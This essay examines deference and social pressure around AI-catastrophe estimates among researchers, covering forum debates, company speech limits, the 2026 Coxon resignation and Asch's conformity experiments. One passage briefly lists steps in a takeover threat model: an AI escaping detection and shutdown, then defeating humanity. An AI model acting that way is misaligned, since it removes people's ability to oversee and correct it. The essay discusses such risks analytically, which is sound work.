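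Jan Kulveit, who later criticised the survey of existential-security leaders, disagreed. In his experience, about 20% of the students at a selective summer programme had generally good ideas while still at school or in their first year at university, and he would often prefer them to think about how their teachers might be confused. He accepted that Berkeley students probably benefit from deferring, because machine learning is an established field with a shared sense of what good work looks like. But he thought some of the best work by young people in AI alignment hadn't come from following their seniors, and cited a well-known paper on how an AI might acquire goals of its own during training. The FAQ's author replied that the paper's junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at MIRI and elsewhere while writing it.

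Even if the FAQ's percentages are right, its advice could be bad for the field. Suppose that deferring for three years improves the work of 95 newcomers out of 100 by one unit each and harms the work of the other five. The field still gains unless those five lose more than 19 units each on average. People who believe, as Ngo does, that a handful of thinkers produce most of the important ideas may think such a loss quite possible. One commenter with this worry recalled an interview in which Hinton told beginners to trust their intuitions, because if their intuitions were bad, they wouldn't become good researchers anyway. The commenter suspected that Hinton was generalising from his own luck, but still feared that the movement would teach a future Hinton or Yudkowsky to be too deferential.

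Another danger is that three years of deferring will change what a person finds interesting. One participant thought physicists could have discovered much of quantum information theory decades earlier. In this account, many young physicists were curious about what quantum mechanics meant, but their seniors told them to stop philosophising and calculate. They did, and came to think the question was foolish. By the fourth year of their PhDs, many would have said they were glad to have changed. The FAQ's author thought this sounded like a just-so story and would still bet against any particular beginner, but agreed that people sometimes absorb the surrounding culture and forget the question they cared about. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* also warned that deferring early can form habits of thought that are hard to override later, and advised people who want to make discoveries to be especially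 sceptical about the subjects they plan to specialise in.

The FAQ allows beginners to sometimes disagree with experts. In one example, Bob asks Alice, an expert in AI alignment, what to work on, and she suggests making neural networks more robust. Bob thinks about how that would reduce the danger and concludes that limiting an AI's side effects is more valuable. The FAQ advises him to follow his own conclusion, since robustness is unlikely to be fifty times as valuable. When a reader asked how this fitted with deferring for three years, the FAQ's author explained that Alice had given Bob only about five minutes, whereas the advice to defer was meant for beginners who receive hours of feedback from senior people.

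All of this advice is about choosing a project. In principle, a student can let her supervisor choose her project for three years and still disagree with the supervisor about the chance of extinction.

In the MATS programme, newcomers do alignment research under experienced mentors. One worry about it was that participants would defer to their mentors and fail to examine important assumptions, which would make the field's thinking worse. A commenter thought the opposite problem was more serious, arguing that newcomers who don't learn from experienced people rely on other newcomers, which is one source of naive opinions. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach and who didn't believe too strongly that deference is bad.

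MATS replied that if nobody absorbs the experts' models, the field fills with naive and overconfident opinions. It therefore selects people partly for their ability to learn from mentors, and has generally not accepted anyone without a mentor. It also said that the field gets stuck with its existing ideas if everybody absorbs the models and then defers to them, so it has participants examine their assumptions and debate them with each other. This is a sensible plan, but the reply gave no evidence that it works. MATS could find out by asking participants for their catastrophe estimates at the beginning and end of the programme, and checking whether they had moved towards their own mentors' figures.

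### Speaking before the model is finished

In 2026 a newcomer on LessWrong described going to the opposite extreme from Nanda. The newcomer saw little chance of improving on Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts of when AGI would arrive, because both were smarter, had better information and had spent thousands more hours on the question. Choosing between them seemed just as hopeless, because they had surely thought of every consideration a beginner might use. The newcomer half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

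This resembles Nanda's advice to pick one of ten theories at random, but it makes much less sense for a forecast. A researcher can't learn ten theories at once, but the newcomer could average the six forecasts or choose a career that would be reasonable under most of them.

The newcomer later decided that this reasoning about whom to trust had been a way to feel rigorous and humble without forming a view. People who defer blindly can't tell how new evidence should change their opinion, and if many people do it, surveys and prediction markets become less informative. The newcomer also noticed that both usual pieces of advice are too vague. Nobody who says "form your own views" wants a beginner to ignore every existing forecast and learn machine learning from scratch. And someone told to "defer to the experts" could follow Yudkowsky, a forecasting website, or a typical professor who has thought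 about the question for twenty minutes. The newcomer ended up recommending deliberate deference, which requires studying the subject enough to know why the experts believe what they do.

*11 ways to be less deferential* is about how to speak up with less preparation. Fear of being extremely ignorant had discouraged its writer from airing opinions. The writer reads slowly, AI news comes quickly, and there always seemed to be another series of posts and responses to read before writing anything. It helped to accept being ignorant and have views anyway. The writer argues that everyone is fairly ignorant, and that if people wait until they aren't, only those who don't notice or don't care about their ignorance will speak. It is also often quicker to say what you think and let others correct you than to read everything first.

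The writer suggests starting with broad questions, such as whether people should stop AI development, because people can discuss these reasonably well without knowing many technical details. Some other suggestions are half-serious. Since people tend to defer to those with higher status, it helps to be high-status or arrogant, and anyone who is neither can practice by talking to children.

One reader of the post had found low status useful because people in a group may defer to a high-status member and follow them into error. With low status, the reader's ideas would persuade people only on their merits, so the reader could speak freely and do little harm as long as they were polite. The reader was right about harm to others, but the graduate student feared harm to himself and also doubted that people would consider his ideas on their merits.

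Established people do sometimes publish disagreements without a finished model. In November 2026, Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI experts, published *Live disagreements with people around me*, a list of "very quickly written points" on which her own impression differed from other people's. She thought it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping AI too much, and saw little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time. She admitted that the opposing view on the second point seemed so strange to her that she might be missing something. The post had 398 points, but Grace, like Christiano, was already well known.

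### Having a view, showing reasoning and admitting deference

The advice to have an inside view combines three separable expectations: that a researcher has her own view, that she shows her reasoning when she makes a claim, and that she is open about deferring.

If Hanna thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction, she has a view, even if it is only a hunch. If her colleagues expect everyone to have a view, they have to tolerate some that differ from their leaders', which makes it easier for her to speak up. But a colleague who has no view then has a reason to adopt someone else's without saying so, or to exaggerate a small difference to seem original.

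Showing her reasoning helps Hanna when she disagrees with someone famous, because it gives people something to judge besides her reputation. She can do this without having an opinion on the whole question. For example, she can say that she has no idea how likely extinction is but that one step in Yudkowsky's argument fails, and explain why. This becomes a burden only if people expect her to defend every other step, a standard that established researchers don't always meet.

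Being open about deference takes the least work. Hanna can say that she got her date for AGI from Cotra and hasn't checked it, and nobody will count her as a second forecaster. Embarrassment makes this difficult, and it comes mostly from the belief that a good researcher would have worked out the date herself. Nanda suggests that people should be able to do what more competent people recommend without guilt or loss of status. If Hanna's colleagues agreed with him, she could admit to borrowing the date and still argue with Cotra about anything she had studied herself.

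## How the cost of an estimate depends on the audience

If Hanna gave her 5% estimate in an office full of Yudkowsky's admirers, her colleagues might ask what she had overlooked. Her relatives might hear the same number at dinner and ask why governments let anyone build such a thing. Sceptics on the forums have complained of pressure to raise their estimates. People with high estimates have also met suspicion, mostly from audiences outside the safety community.

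### Sceptics on the forums

In January 2023, Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote on the EA Forum about why very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, made him uneasy. His own estimate was about 10%, apparently over the same period. He still thought the danger was important, but he felt social pressure to treat one disputed question as settled.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk of AI catastrophe by dividing the path to it into steps, giving each a probability and multiplying them. This method tends to produce low numbers, and Soares had argued that it is biased. Sempere wanted to give Soares's argument some weight while allowing that a catastrophe might require several separate things to go wrong. He said the people around him expected him simply to accept that Soares had refuted the method.

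Treating Soares's view as settled rather than likely can change a reader's estimate a lot. Suppose the step-by-step method gives 5%, and someone who rejects it says 60%. A reader who thinks Soares is 70% likely to be right should say about 44%. If she treats the question as settled, she says 60%.

Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates. He suspected that leaders there associated arguments for high risk with being rational, which gave newcomers a strong social reason to be persuaded. He admitted that he was largely reacting to a worldview he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held.

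A reader who thought the risk was extremely high found Soares's argument convincing, but agreed that it was too strong to say he had "debunked" the method. The reader also agreed that there was some social pressure in the Bay Area, but thought there was more pressure in the other direction almost everywhere else. The idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and this reader had found it easier to judge fairly with friends who were willing to discuss it. Sempere thought such a circle of friends created pressure, but this reader saw it as protection from pressure.

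Someone who worked at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours found the pessimists' arguments persuasive but lowered the resulting estimate to near 5% because of worries like Sempere's. They pointed out that such discounting might encourage pessimists to exaggerate. If listeners halve every estimate, a speaker who wants them to believe 20% has a reason to say 40%. Another commenter didn't see this happening, and suspected that many people say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule out a catastrophe.

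In a separate discussion, the forum user titotal referred to "massive social pressure" on people who doubt the danger. Another sceptic replied that they didn't feel this pressure strongly. They didn't think people had unfairly maligned or censored their views much, but said people had largely ignored their arguments.

According to a third participant, one of the two sceptics, titotal, gave an estimate closer to the lifetime risk of being killed by lightning than to that of dying from heart disease, while the second sceptic's was fairly close to the community's median. The second sceptic replied that they disagreed with the community in other ways. For instance, they would accept a noticeably higher risk in return for faster AI progress, and didn't much mind if humans lost control to AI. These opinions seem at least as provocative as a low estimate, yet this person reported little pressure.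 Two people are too few to show whether the size of the estimate affected the pressure.

The third participant also warned that people at either end of a range of views often feel unfairly treated. If most of a group wants a minimum wage of $15 an hour, someone who wants none and someone who wants $40 may both feel pressure to moderate their views. Pessimists can lose credibility on the forums too. Sempere commented "pretty wild stuff" after recalling that he had met someone at a social event who gave a 96% chance of doom by 2070 and was poorly calibrated on a practice tool.

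### When readers ignore a post and when they punish its author

Suppose Hanna spends 20 hours writing a post that defends her 5% estimate. If everyone ignores it, she has wasted 20 hours, but her job prospects are the same as before. If readers punish her for it, she may also lose a grant or an invitation she would otherwise have received.

Being punished and being ignored also have different remedies. Hanna can protect herself from punishment by posting anonymously, but readers may then be even more likely to ignore her. A funder can promise not to hold her estimate against her, but that won't make anyone read her post. An ignored post at least stays on the site, where someone may find it years later, whereas fear of punishment may stop her from writing it.

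Being ignored can hurt a newcomer who disagrees with famous researchers about AI catastrophe almost as much as being penalized. If she needs attention to get hired, and people reply only to those who agree with the famous researchers, she will fall behind even if no one acts against her. But a lack of replies is weak evidence of bias, because readers may have found her argument poor or familiar, or had no time to answer.

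Neglect can also affect which arguments exist. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters pointed out that people who consider the danger absurd will rarely spend years arguing about it, while people who take it seriously may work on their case full-time. Those who do can then answer each newcomer's objection, even if a sceptic who had worked equally hard could have produced a much better one. The forecaster compared them to Christian apologists, who have ready answers to most casual objections, but added that defenders of evolution also have ready answers to creationists. An imbalance in effort therefore doesn't show which side is wrong. The pessimistic reader thought the imbalance mattered less by 2023, because people had been arguing about AI risk for so long that few important considerations could remain undiscovered.

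### A MIRI researcher answers a 2.6% estimate

When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, a prominent philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and gave a much lower estimate. He put the chance that misaligned AI ever kills or permanently disempowers humanity at 2.6%. He reached this by multiplying five probabilities:

- 90% that people build AI capable of deciding to seize power;
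- 30% that ordinary training fails to align it;
- 30% that better alignment methods also fail;
- 40% that people don't catch the AI misbehaving and shut it down in time;
- 80% that the AI is then able to defeat humanity.

Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk at 2.6% and called himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who had studied the subject. He had to defend such a low estimate against MIRI, but he used the same estimate to warn everyone else. He thought it was insane for humanity to face even that much risk, and encouraged many of his readers to look for jobs in alignment.

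Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, published a long reply to the review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He called the blogger smart and sincere, recommended the review, and praised him for admitting how serious even a small risk of extinction is. But he also said the review contained many invalid steps and some outright falsehoods. His main objection was that Bentham's Bulldog had committed what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people give a moderate probability to each stage, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and so get a product that is too low.

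This is the same methodological dispute that Sempere had described, but Harms argued it in public. He accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, and gave an example of careless use producing too high a number. Someone who casually gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years is committed to a 63% chance of catastrophe. The blogger's result is also sensitive to his middle three figures, and would be 9% if each were 50%.

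Harms had talked to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog and checked his paraphrase of the five stages with him. When another user suggested that he had read one technical term too narrowly, Harms added a note saying that much of one section might fail. He also didn't want the blogger to become as confident as he was. He thought it would be a mistake for a non-expert to become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short popular book.

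The exchange shows that someone can give a low estimate and get a serious answer from the institute whose leaders he is criticising. But Bentham's Bulldog was already well known, and a first-year researcher might have received less attention or less courtesy.

### High estimates in universities

Academics were long suspicious of people who worried about extinction. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered this community "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

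Some of this suspicion was about how people in the field worked. Many published on LessWrong instead of in academic venues, and Krueger thought unsupported claims there had convinced some established researchers that its users were confident because they knew so little. A student with a high estimate who published at a respected conference might therefore have faced less suspicion. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so a student who worries about extinction probably has less to fear from academics than one did ten years ago.

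### What company researchers can say

A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything that might make the company look bad. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said this affected which projects people chose, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may not let them publish. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. A former researcher at the company said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its dangers.

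This testimony concerns one company, and papers more than personal estimates. But it suggests that a researcher there had more trouble publishing bad news than good news, the reverse of what Sempere and titotal reported from their own circles.

In 2025 people debated on LessWrong whether safety researchers at AI companies should speak up anyway. Bagiński and Buteau argued in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that people who had joined these companies to make AI safer, but would prefer a ban on AGI, should say so publicly.

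Soares argued to Neel Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, that even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda doubted that a few employees would matter when Hinton had already spoken. He would have been shocked if more than 50 employees had publicly asked the world to shut down every AI company, including their own.

Nanda didn't expect a company to fire someone for saying this once. He thought it would probably stop letting that person do interviews, and might fire them if they kept doing interviews after managers had told them not to. He was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general, including those who had said nothing, as "radical troublemakers" and listen to them less. He thought this had already happened to some extent, and preferred to raise concerns inside the company.

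Soares replied that researchers who talk cheerfully about their work on podcasts, and never mention that they would rather everyone stopped, give listeners the impression that scientists have the danger under control. If a company withdrew permission for interviews because a researcher had casually mentioned this view, he thought the researcher should consider leaving and publicly explain why. Nanda agreed that people might draw false conclusions from his own interviews, but thought influence inside the company was worth that risk.

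A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind sided with Soares. At OpenAI, they had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but often couldn't identify anything specific worth fearing. For a while, they hardly cared about leaving OpenAI but were still afraid of angering people enough to be fired. People can therefore greatly overestimate how much status they would lose by speaking publicly.

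By July 2026, many employees were willing to sign a milder request. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories far outnumbered Nanda's 50, but they weren't asking for their companies to be shut down. A junior employee also takes less risk by signing a letter alongside a thousand colleagues, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, than by posting alone.

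### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), left two months before he would have received his equity. He lost the equity by leaving, so his case doesn't show what he would have lost by posting the same warning and staying.

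Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, they were already changing what they said depending on who was listening.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then posted that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, the estimate Tom's Hardware had used in its headline. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

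Other researchers would not have found Hubinger's number surprising. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

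Outside the field, many people treated Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that 10% can express great uncertainty about a new technology inside a lab, but to an outsider it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found responses such as Hubinger's more shocking than the resignation.

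Sempere had used a figure of about 10% to explain why he was less worried than the people around him, though few people outside the field would have found it reassuring. Hubinger's number looks similar but covers a single decade, while Sempere's covers the period to 2070. If the risk stayed at 10% every decade from 2026, the total would reach about 37% by 2070, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic.

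The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", while Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". It also reports that Gary Marcus knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. AI safety researchers are said to dismiss Marcus too easily. David Sacks, who chairs a council of presidential advisers on science and technology, wanted Anthropic to postpone its share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. An employee's estimate could therefore threaten the company's plans, so managers have a reason to care about it even if they agree with the number.

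Public reactions also change over time. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's similar warning on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right, because by September many Americans were already angry about AI companies' data centres. Hubinger's support probably helped too, and popular posts attract more attention, but none of these factors makes Coxon's argument stronger than Leike's.

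Reassuring the public may not be much safer for company employees. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that almost everything AI companies say about their technology sounds suspicious. When they promise that AI will transform people's lives, many users see little in their own experience to justify the excitement. If an Anthropic employee had announced a 0.1% chance of extinction just before the share sale, people might well have accused them of protecting the share price.

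### What a senior person's number changes for juniors

A junior researcher at Anthropic who thinks extinction is fairly likely can now say so and point out that the head of alignment science agrees. Because Hubinger said "more than 10%", she can give 60% without contradicting him. In his 2025 debate with Nanda, Soares had already mentioned Hubinger as evidence that someone could speak this openly and still work at Anthropic. But a company may be less tolerant of candour from a new employee than from a senior scientist it can't easily replace.

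A junior colleague who thinks the chance is 1% may now find it harder to say so, because she would be contradicting a senior colleague about a number that millions of people have read. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, she would also be disagreeing with most of the people who could promote her. But The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Hubinger's estimate was personal, not a company forecast, which should make it easier for colleagues to give a different one. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

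Several less prominent employees spoke up after Hubinger did. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote in a personal capacity that she also thought the industry needed to slow down. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, said he would give up his equity for a 1% higher chance of survival, and insisted that he and his colleagues were truly scared and that this was not clever marketing. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which quotes a CNN report, says dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon.

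These statements show that some staff felt able to join in once Coxon and Hubinger had spoken. They don't show that Hubinger's number was the reason, since more than a thousand employees had already signed the July letter. Reporters were also looking for reactions to a warning, so their articles are a poor guide to how many employees had lower estimates. Someone who posted nothing may have disagreed, been afraid, or agreed and seen no need to say so.

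A researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that staff may lose bargaining power as AI learns to do their jobs. If so, speaking up could become riskier, especially for junior staff, whose work may be easier to automate.

*AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers, some of them among the most sought-after scientists in the world, who were outspoken online and repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies. Hollander's theory of idiosyncrasy credit would predict this, but such people could also find other jobs easily. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom believed the reason was that they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. This is only one employee's explanation and doesn't mention a catastrophe estimate, but it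 still gives a junior colleague a reason to hesitate.

The table lists, for each audience, who might be penalized for giving a low or a high estimate. "Documented" means that someone has described the penalty or the hostile reaction, which is much weaker than showing that people regularly lose jobs or grants over their estimates.

| Audience | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users | Sceptics, who report social pressure or neglect (documented) | People close to certainty, whom forecasters may trust less (documented in one case) |
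| Company staff | Juniors whose senior colleagues have published high numbers (conjectured) | Researchers who want to publish on AI's dangers (documented at OpenAI) or give interviews (conjectured) |
| Academics | Students whose supervisors work on extinction risk (conjectured) | People who worried about extinction before the subject became popular (documented) |
| The public | Employees who seem to be protecting their company (conjectured) | Employees who seem to be confessing to recklessness or marketing their product (documented) |

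## Ways to show who is deferring and to protect disagreement

Some proposals would help show where an estimate like Hanna's 25% came from, and others would make it safer for her to say 5%. These aims can conflict, because asking Hanna whom she defers to can also expose a disagreement she was afraid to voice.

### Why people can't simply defer less

*Dangers of deference* (TsviBT, 2022) lists several harms besides double counting. People have less reason to look for evidence if they are going to defer anyway. They may also adopt an opinion the other person doesn't hold. For example, if a famous researcher sounds calm in public to avoid alarming people, admirers may conclude that there is little to worry about.

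A commenter called deference "parasitic" and compared it to a forecasting tournament in which nearly everyone copies whoever looked best at the start. The results would be useless unless that person happened to be very good. TsviBT replied that people have to defer on most questions, because the world is too complicated for anyone to work through alone and groups need to coordinate. A team of twenty would never start a project if each member first had to settle every disputed question personally.

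Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Dangers of deference*, another reader said that delegating beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, if they delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. That condition is awkward for AI safety, because almost no mainstream thinker took the danger seriously in the 1990s.

The critic who had called deference parasitic accepted that "defer less" might be bad advice for most people. TsviBT agreed that it was good advice for effective altruists, who defer unusually often. Another commenter thought people should defer by default when a field has 10,000 experts who are 95% sure of their claims, but look at the evidence themselves when it has 100 experts who are 60% sure. Much of AI safety is closer to the second case.

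Researchers can also defer to a senior colleague about what to investigate without adopting that colleague's conclusion. If a senior colleague tells Hanna that extinction is 95% likely, she can spend a month studying the colleague's arguments and keep her own estimate at 5% until she has finished.

### Naming the source of an estimate

Since people will go on deferring, Clarke suggested in 2022 that they say whom they are deferring to and how, and that anyone who asks for a forecast also ask how the person arrived at it. Clarke's post gives three examples of what people might say about when AGI will arrive. One speaker has put their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's bio anchors framework after 30 minutes' thought and got 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all the framework's assumptions. Another says "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", because Cotra seems to have thought about the question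 most. A third has no independent view and says, "I honestly don't know who to defer to".

The word "defer" can still mislead. A commenter on Clarke's post pointed out that some people use it to mean adopting another person's probability, while others mean only moving towards it. Suppose Hanna's own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century is 5%, and Ruth, the senior colleague she trusts, says 95%. If Hanna says that she defers to Ruth, a listener might think she now believes 95%. It would be clearer for her to state both estimates and say that she gives Ruth's 22% of the weight and so arrives at 25%.

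Omar, another colleague, wants to average ten people's opinions and count each person equally. One of them is Ruth, and the other nine are in Hanna's position. If he hears only their final estimates, 25% from each of the nine and 95% from Ruth, he gets an average of 32%. Ruth then has 30% of the influence on his answer, although he meant to give her 10%. If the nine also tell him their independent impressions, he can average those with Ruth's estimate and get 14%. This counts Ruth only once, though the nine impressions may still share errors.

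The same correction raises the average when people defer to an optimist. If the nine each have an impression of 60% and give 22% of the weight to someone who says 5%, they will report about 48%. Omar would get an average of 43.5% from the group's final estimates and 54.5% from the group's impressions.

Naming Ruth also helps when she changes her mind. If she finds a mistake in her argument and lowers her estimate to 50%, Omar can work out that Hanna's estimate should fall from 25% to 15%.

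*Tools for deferring gracefully* (TsviBT, 2025) describes more techniques of this kind. One is to say what would end your trust in the person you follow. TsviBT couldn't judge a technical argument about the origin of COVID-19, but would stop trusting an expert who made visible errors on important points, had often made plausible arguments that turned out wrong, or had fake credentials. Hanna could say that she would stop deferring to Ruth if Ruth had no answer to Christiano's main objections. People who can't persuade Hanna about AI could then still persuade her to stop deferring to Ruth.

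People with strong opinions they took from someone else can also send critics to the source. Some communities expect people to either answer an objection or change their mind, so those who are deferring have to pretend they have a worked-out position. TsviBT would let them say that they trust, say, Carol on this question, and that anyone who wants to persuade them should debate her. This spares newcomers from defending an argument they haven't checked, but it works only if Carol has time to reply.

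Hanna can often avoid relying on Ruth. If she wants her employer to test its AI models for deceptive behaviour, she can argue that even a 5% chance of extinction justifies the expense. TsviBT recommends arguing from a weaker claim you can defend yourself whenever that claim is enough.

TsviBT considers it most respectable to investigate a question and publish the answer, and least respectable to defer while pretending not to. Deferring openly comes in between, and TsviBT calls it "respectable enough".

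Neither Clarke nor TsviBT tested whether a group that follows this advice reaches better estimates. It might not, since people who read the news articles about Japan's economy saw the experts' names and still double-counted. Omar can avoid counting Ruth twice once he knows her name, but he has to remember to do the calculation.

People may not say whom they are deferring to. Evan Gaensbauer, who had earlier traced a prediction to Demis Hassabis, spent a year asking people whom they were deferring to about AI timelines. Most of these conversations were online, and he said that people didn't answer even when he asked directly.

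### Whether people can keep two numbers apart

Hanna may not know what her independent impression is. Emrik, commenting on Clarke's post, thought that impressions and all-things-considered views "bleed into each other over time". Someone who has heard Ruth say 95% every week for a year may find Ruth's arguments more convincing just because they are familiar.

Another forum user, who expected AI to automate AI research soon, usually stated probabilities closer to their independent view to avoid starting a cascade. But they found it hard to remove other people's influence completely, because they had formed that view by talking to many people.

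Hanna can partly solve this by writing down an estimate before she asks anyone else. This works for new questions, such as the chance that a particular safety method will fail, but not for ones she has discussed for years. The commenter who had asked what "defer" means also proposed a survey that would record people's estimates, show them someone else's, and then ask again. This would measure how much their estimates changed, which Clarke's survey of whom people trusted could not.

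Reporting both numbers is also socially risky. If Hanna reports only her overall estimate of 25%, Ruth may see her as a moderate ally. If Hanna adds that she would say 5% based on her own reasoning alone, Ruth can see that they disagree almost completely.

In a reply to *Tools for deferring gracefully*, someone TsviBT had mentored said that a person can realise they are deferring, think it a bad idea, and do it anyway because colleagues and grantmakers reward it. They called being openly independent "a very good way to paint a target on your back". Unlike newcomers who deferred, independent newcomers had to be ready to defend an entire argument from scratch to anyone who asked. TsviBT conceded that this pressure makes many of the tools fail if only one person uses them.

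### Invitations, tentative threads and anonymous surveys

After Yudkowsky urged his critics to speak up in 2022, a commenter summarised advice from a book on avoiding disasters. The book warned that encouraging criticism is often not enough. It advised leaders to admit their own mistakes and to schedule regular conversations with junior staff, so that nobody has to take the initiative to report a problem. Leaders could also hire an outsider for these conversations, since workers are sometimes franker with someone who isn't their boss. The book added that leaders have to accept that some of the criticism will be poor.

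Senior people can also speak last, so that junior researchers can't copy their opinions. An ancient Hebrew court did this by having its junior judges vote first. This should work well when a team is judging a new experiment, but it does little for catastrophe estimates if everyone has already read the senior person's number.

Another reader in the 2022 discussion wanted a thread for "dumb" solutions that would probably never work. Someone objected that people shouldn't call their own honest thinking dumb, and preferred to label quick or uninformed ideas as quick or uninformed. The first reader replied that the label was meant for people who already suspect their ideas are worthless and won't share them unless someone explicitly asks for worthless ideas. Such a thread would have made it easier for the graduate student to publish his private list. But established researchers might never read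 it, and a good objection to Yudkowsky could go unnoticed among bad ones.

Anonymous surveys protect people more completely. The book on disasters advised against them because they suggest to staff that speaking openly isn't safe. The commenter who had summarised it disagreed in the case of effective altruism, believing that retaliation against critics was fairly common there and that experienced members already knew it. A survey would therefore reveal hidden opinions without telling anyone anything new about the danger of speaking. The commenter gave little evidence of how common retaliation was. Where people speak freely, though, a manager who suddenly insists on anonymity may well make them wonder what has changed.

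A survey can also attract an unusual group of people, and anonymity can't correct for those who never answer. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that its estimates were higher than those in other surveys of similar people. The commenter suspected that people with high estimates were overrepresented, or that something had made respondents more willing than usual to give high numbers.

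### What a single ally can do

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on disagreeing with a group. Solomon Asch put one male student in a classroom with several others who were secretly working for him. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and the student answered near the end. In 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. People normally make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students in the main experiment agreed with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

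Asch then varied the number of helpers and their answers.

| What the student faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One person giving a wrong answer | 3.6% |
| Two people giving the same wrong answer | 13.6% |
| Three people | 31.8% |
| Fifteen people | 31.2% |
| A majority, plus one person whose answer was even more wrong | 9% |

When the student had one partner who answered correctly, he made only a quarter as many errors as when he was alone against everyone, even though the majority was still large. The 9% result is more surprising, because that dissenter disagreed with the student as well as with the majority. Similarly, in an office where everyone says 95%, a colleague who says 1% might make it easier for someone else to say 40%.

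A partner who joins the majority can undo the benefit of having had one. In one version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 students remained completely independent. When he then joined the majority, the students began to give in about as often as if they had never had a partner. When he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, students' errors rose less.

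Asch's interviews showed that students gave in for different reasons. Some quickly decided that the others must be right, which resembles epistemic deference. Others thought their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Some of the students who held out came to believe the majority was right but felt obliged to keep reporting what they saw. They gave their independent impression after their all-things-considered view had changed, which Clarke and TsviBT want people to do more often.

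About a quarter of the students in the study never gave in, and 63.2% of the answers were correct, though people often remember the study as proof that nearly everyone conforms. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, a review of 20 introductory textbooks found only one that gave the 63.2% figure.

Asch's students could see the right answer, so they had good reason to trust their own judgment. Hanna has no such way to check whether AI will kill everyone, so it may be sensible for her to move her estimate towards those of people who have studied the question longer. She may also have a job or grant to lose, whereas the students risked little more than embarrassment.

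Later research is closer to her situation. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, using five helpers in each group. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, or 25% when they earned money for being right. On political questions, such as whether the Swiss government should have more power, participants conformed 38% of the time.

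In an older study by Richard Crutchfield, people answered anonymously. Among those who believed others agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, 58% agreed too, compared with 19% of those who answered alone. Anonymity protects people from blame, but what they think others believe can still influence them.

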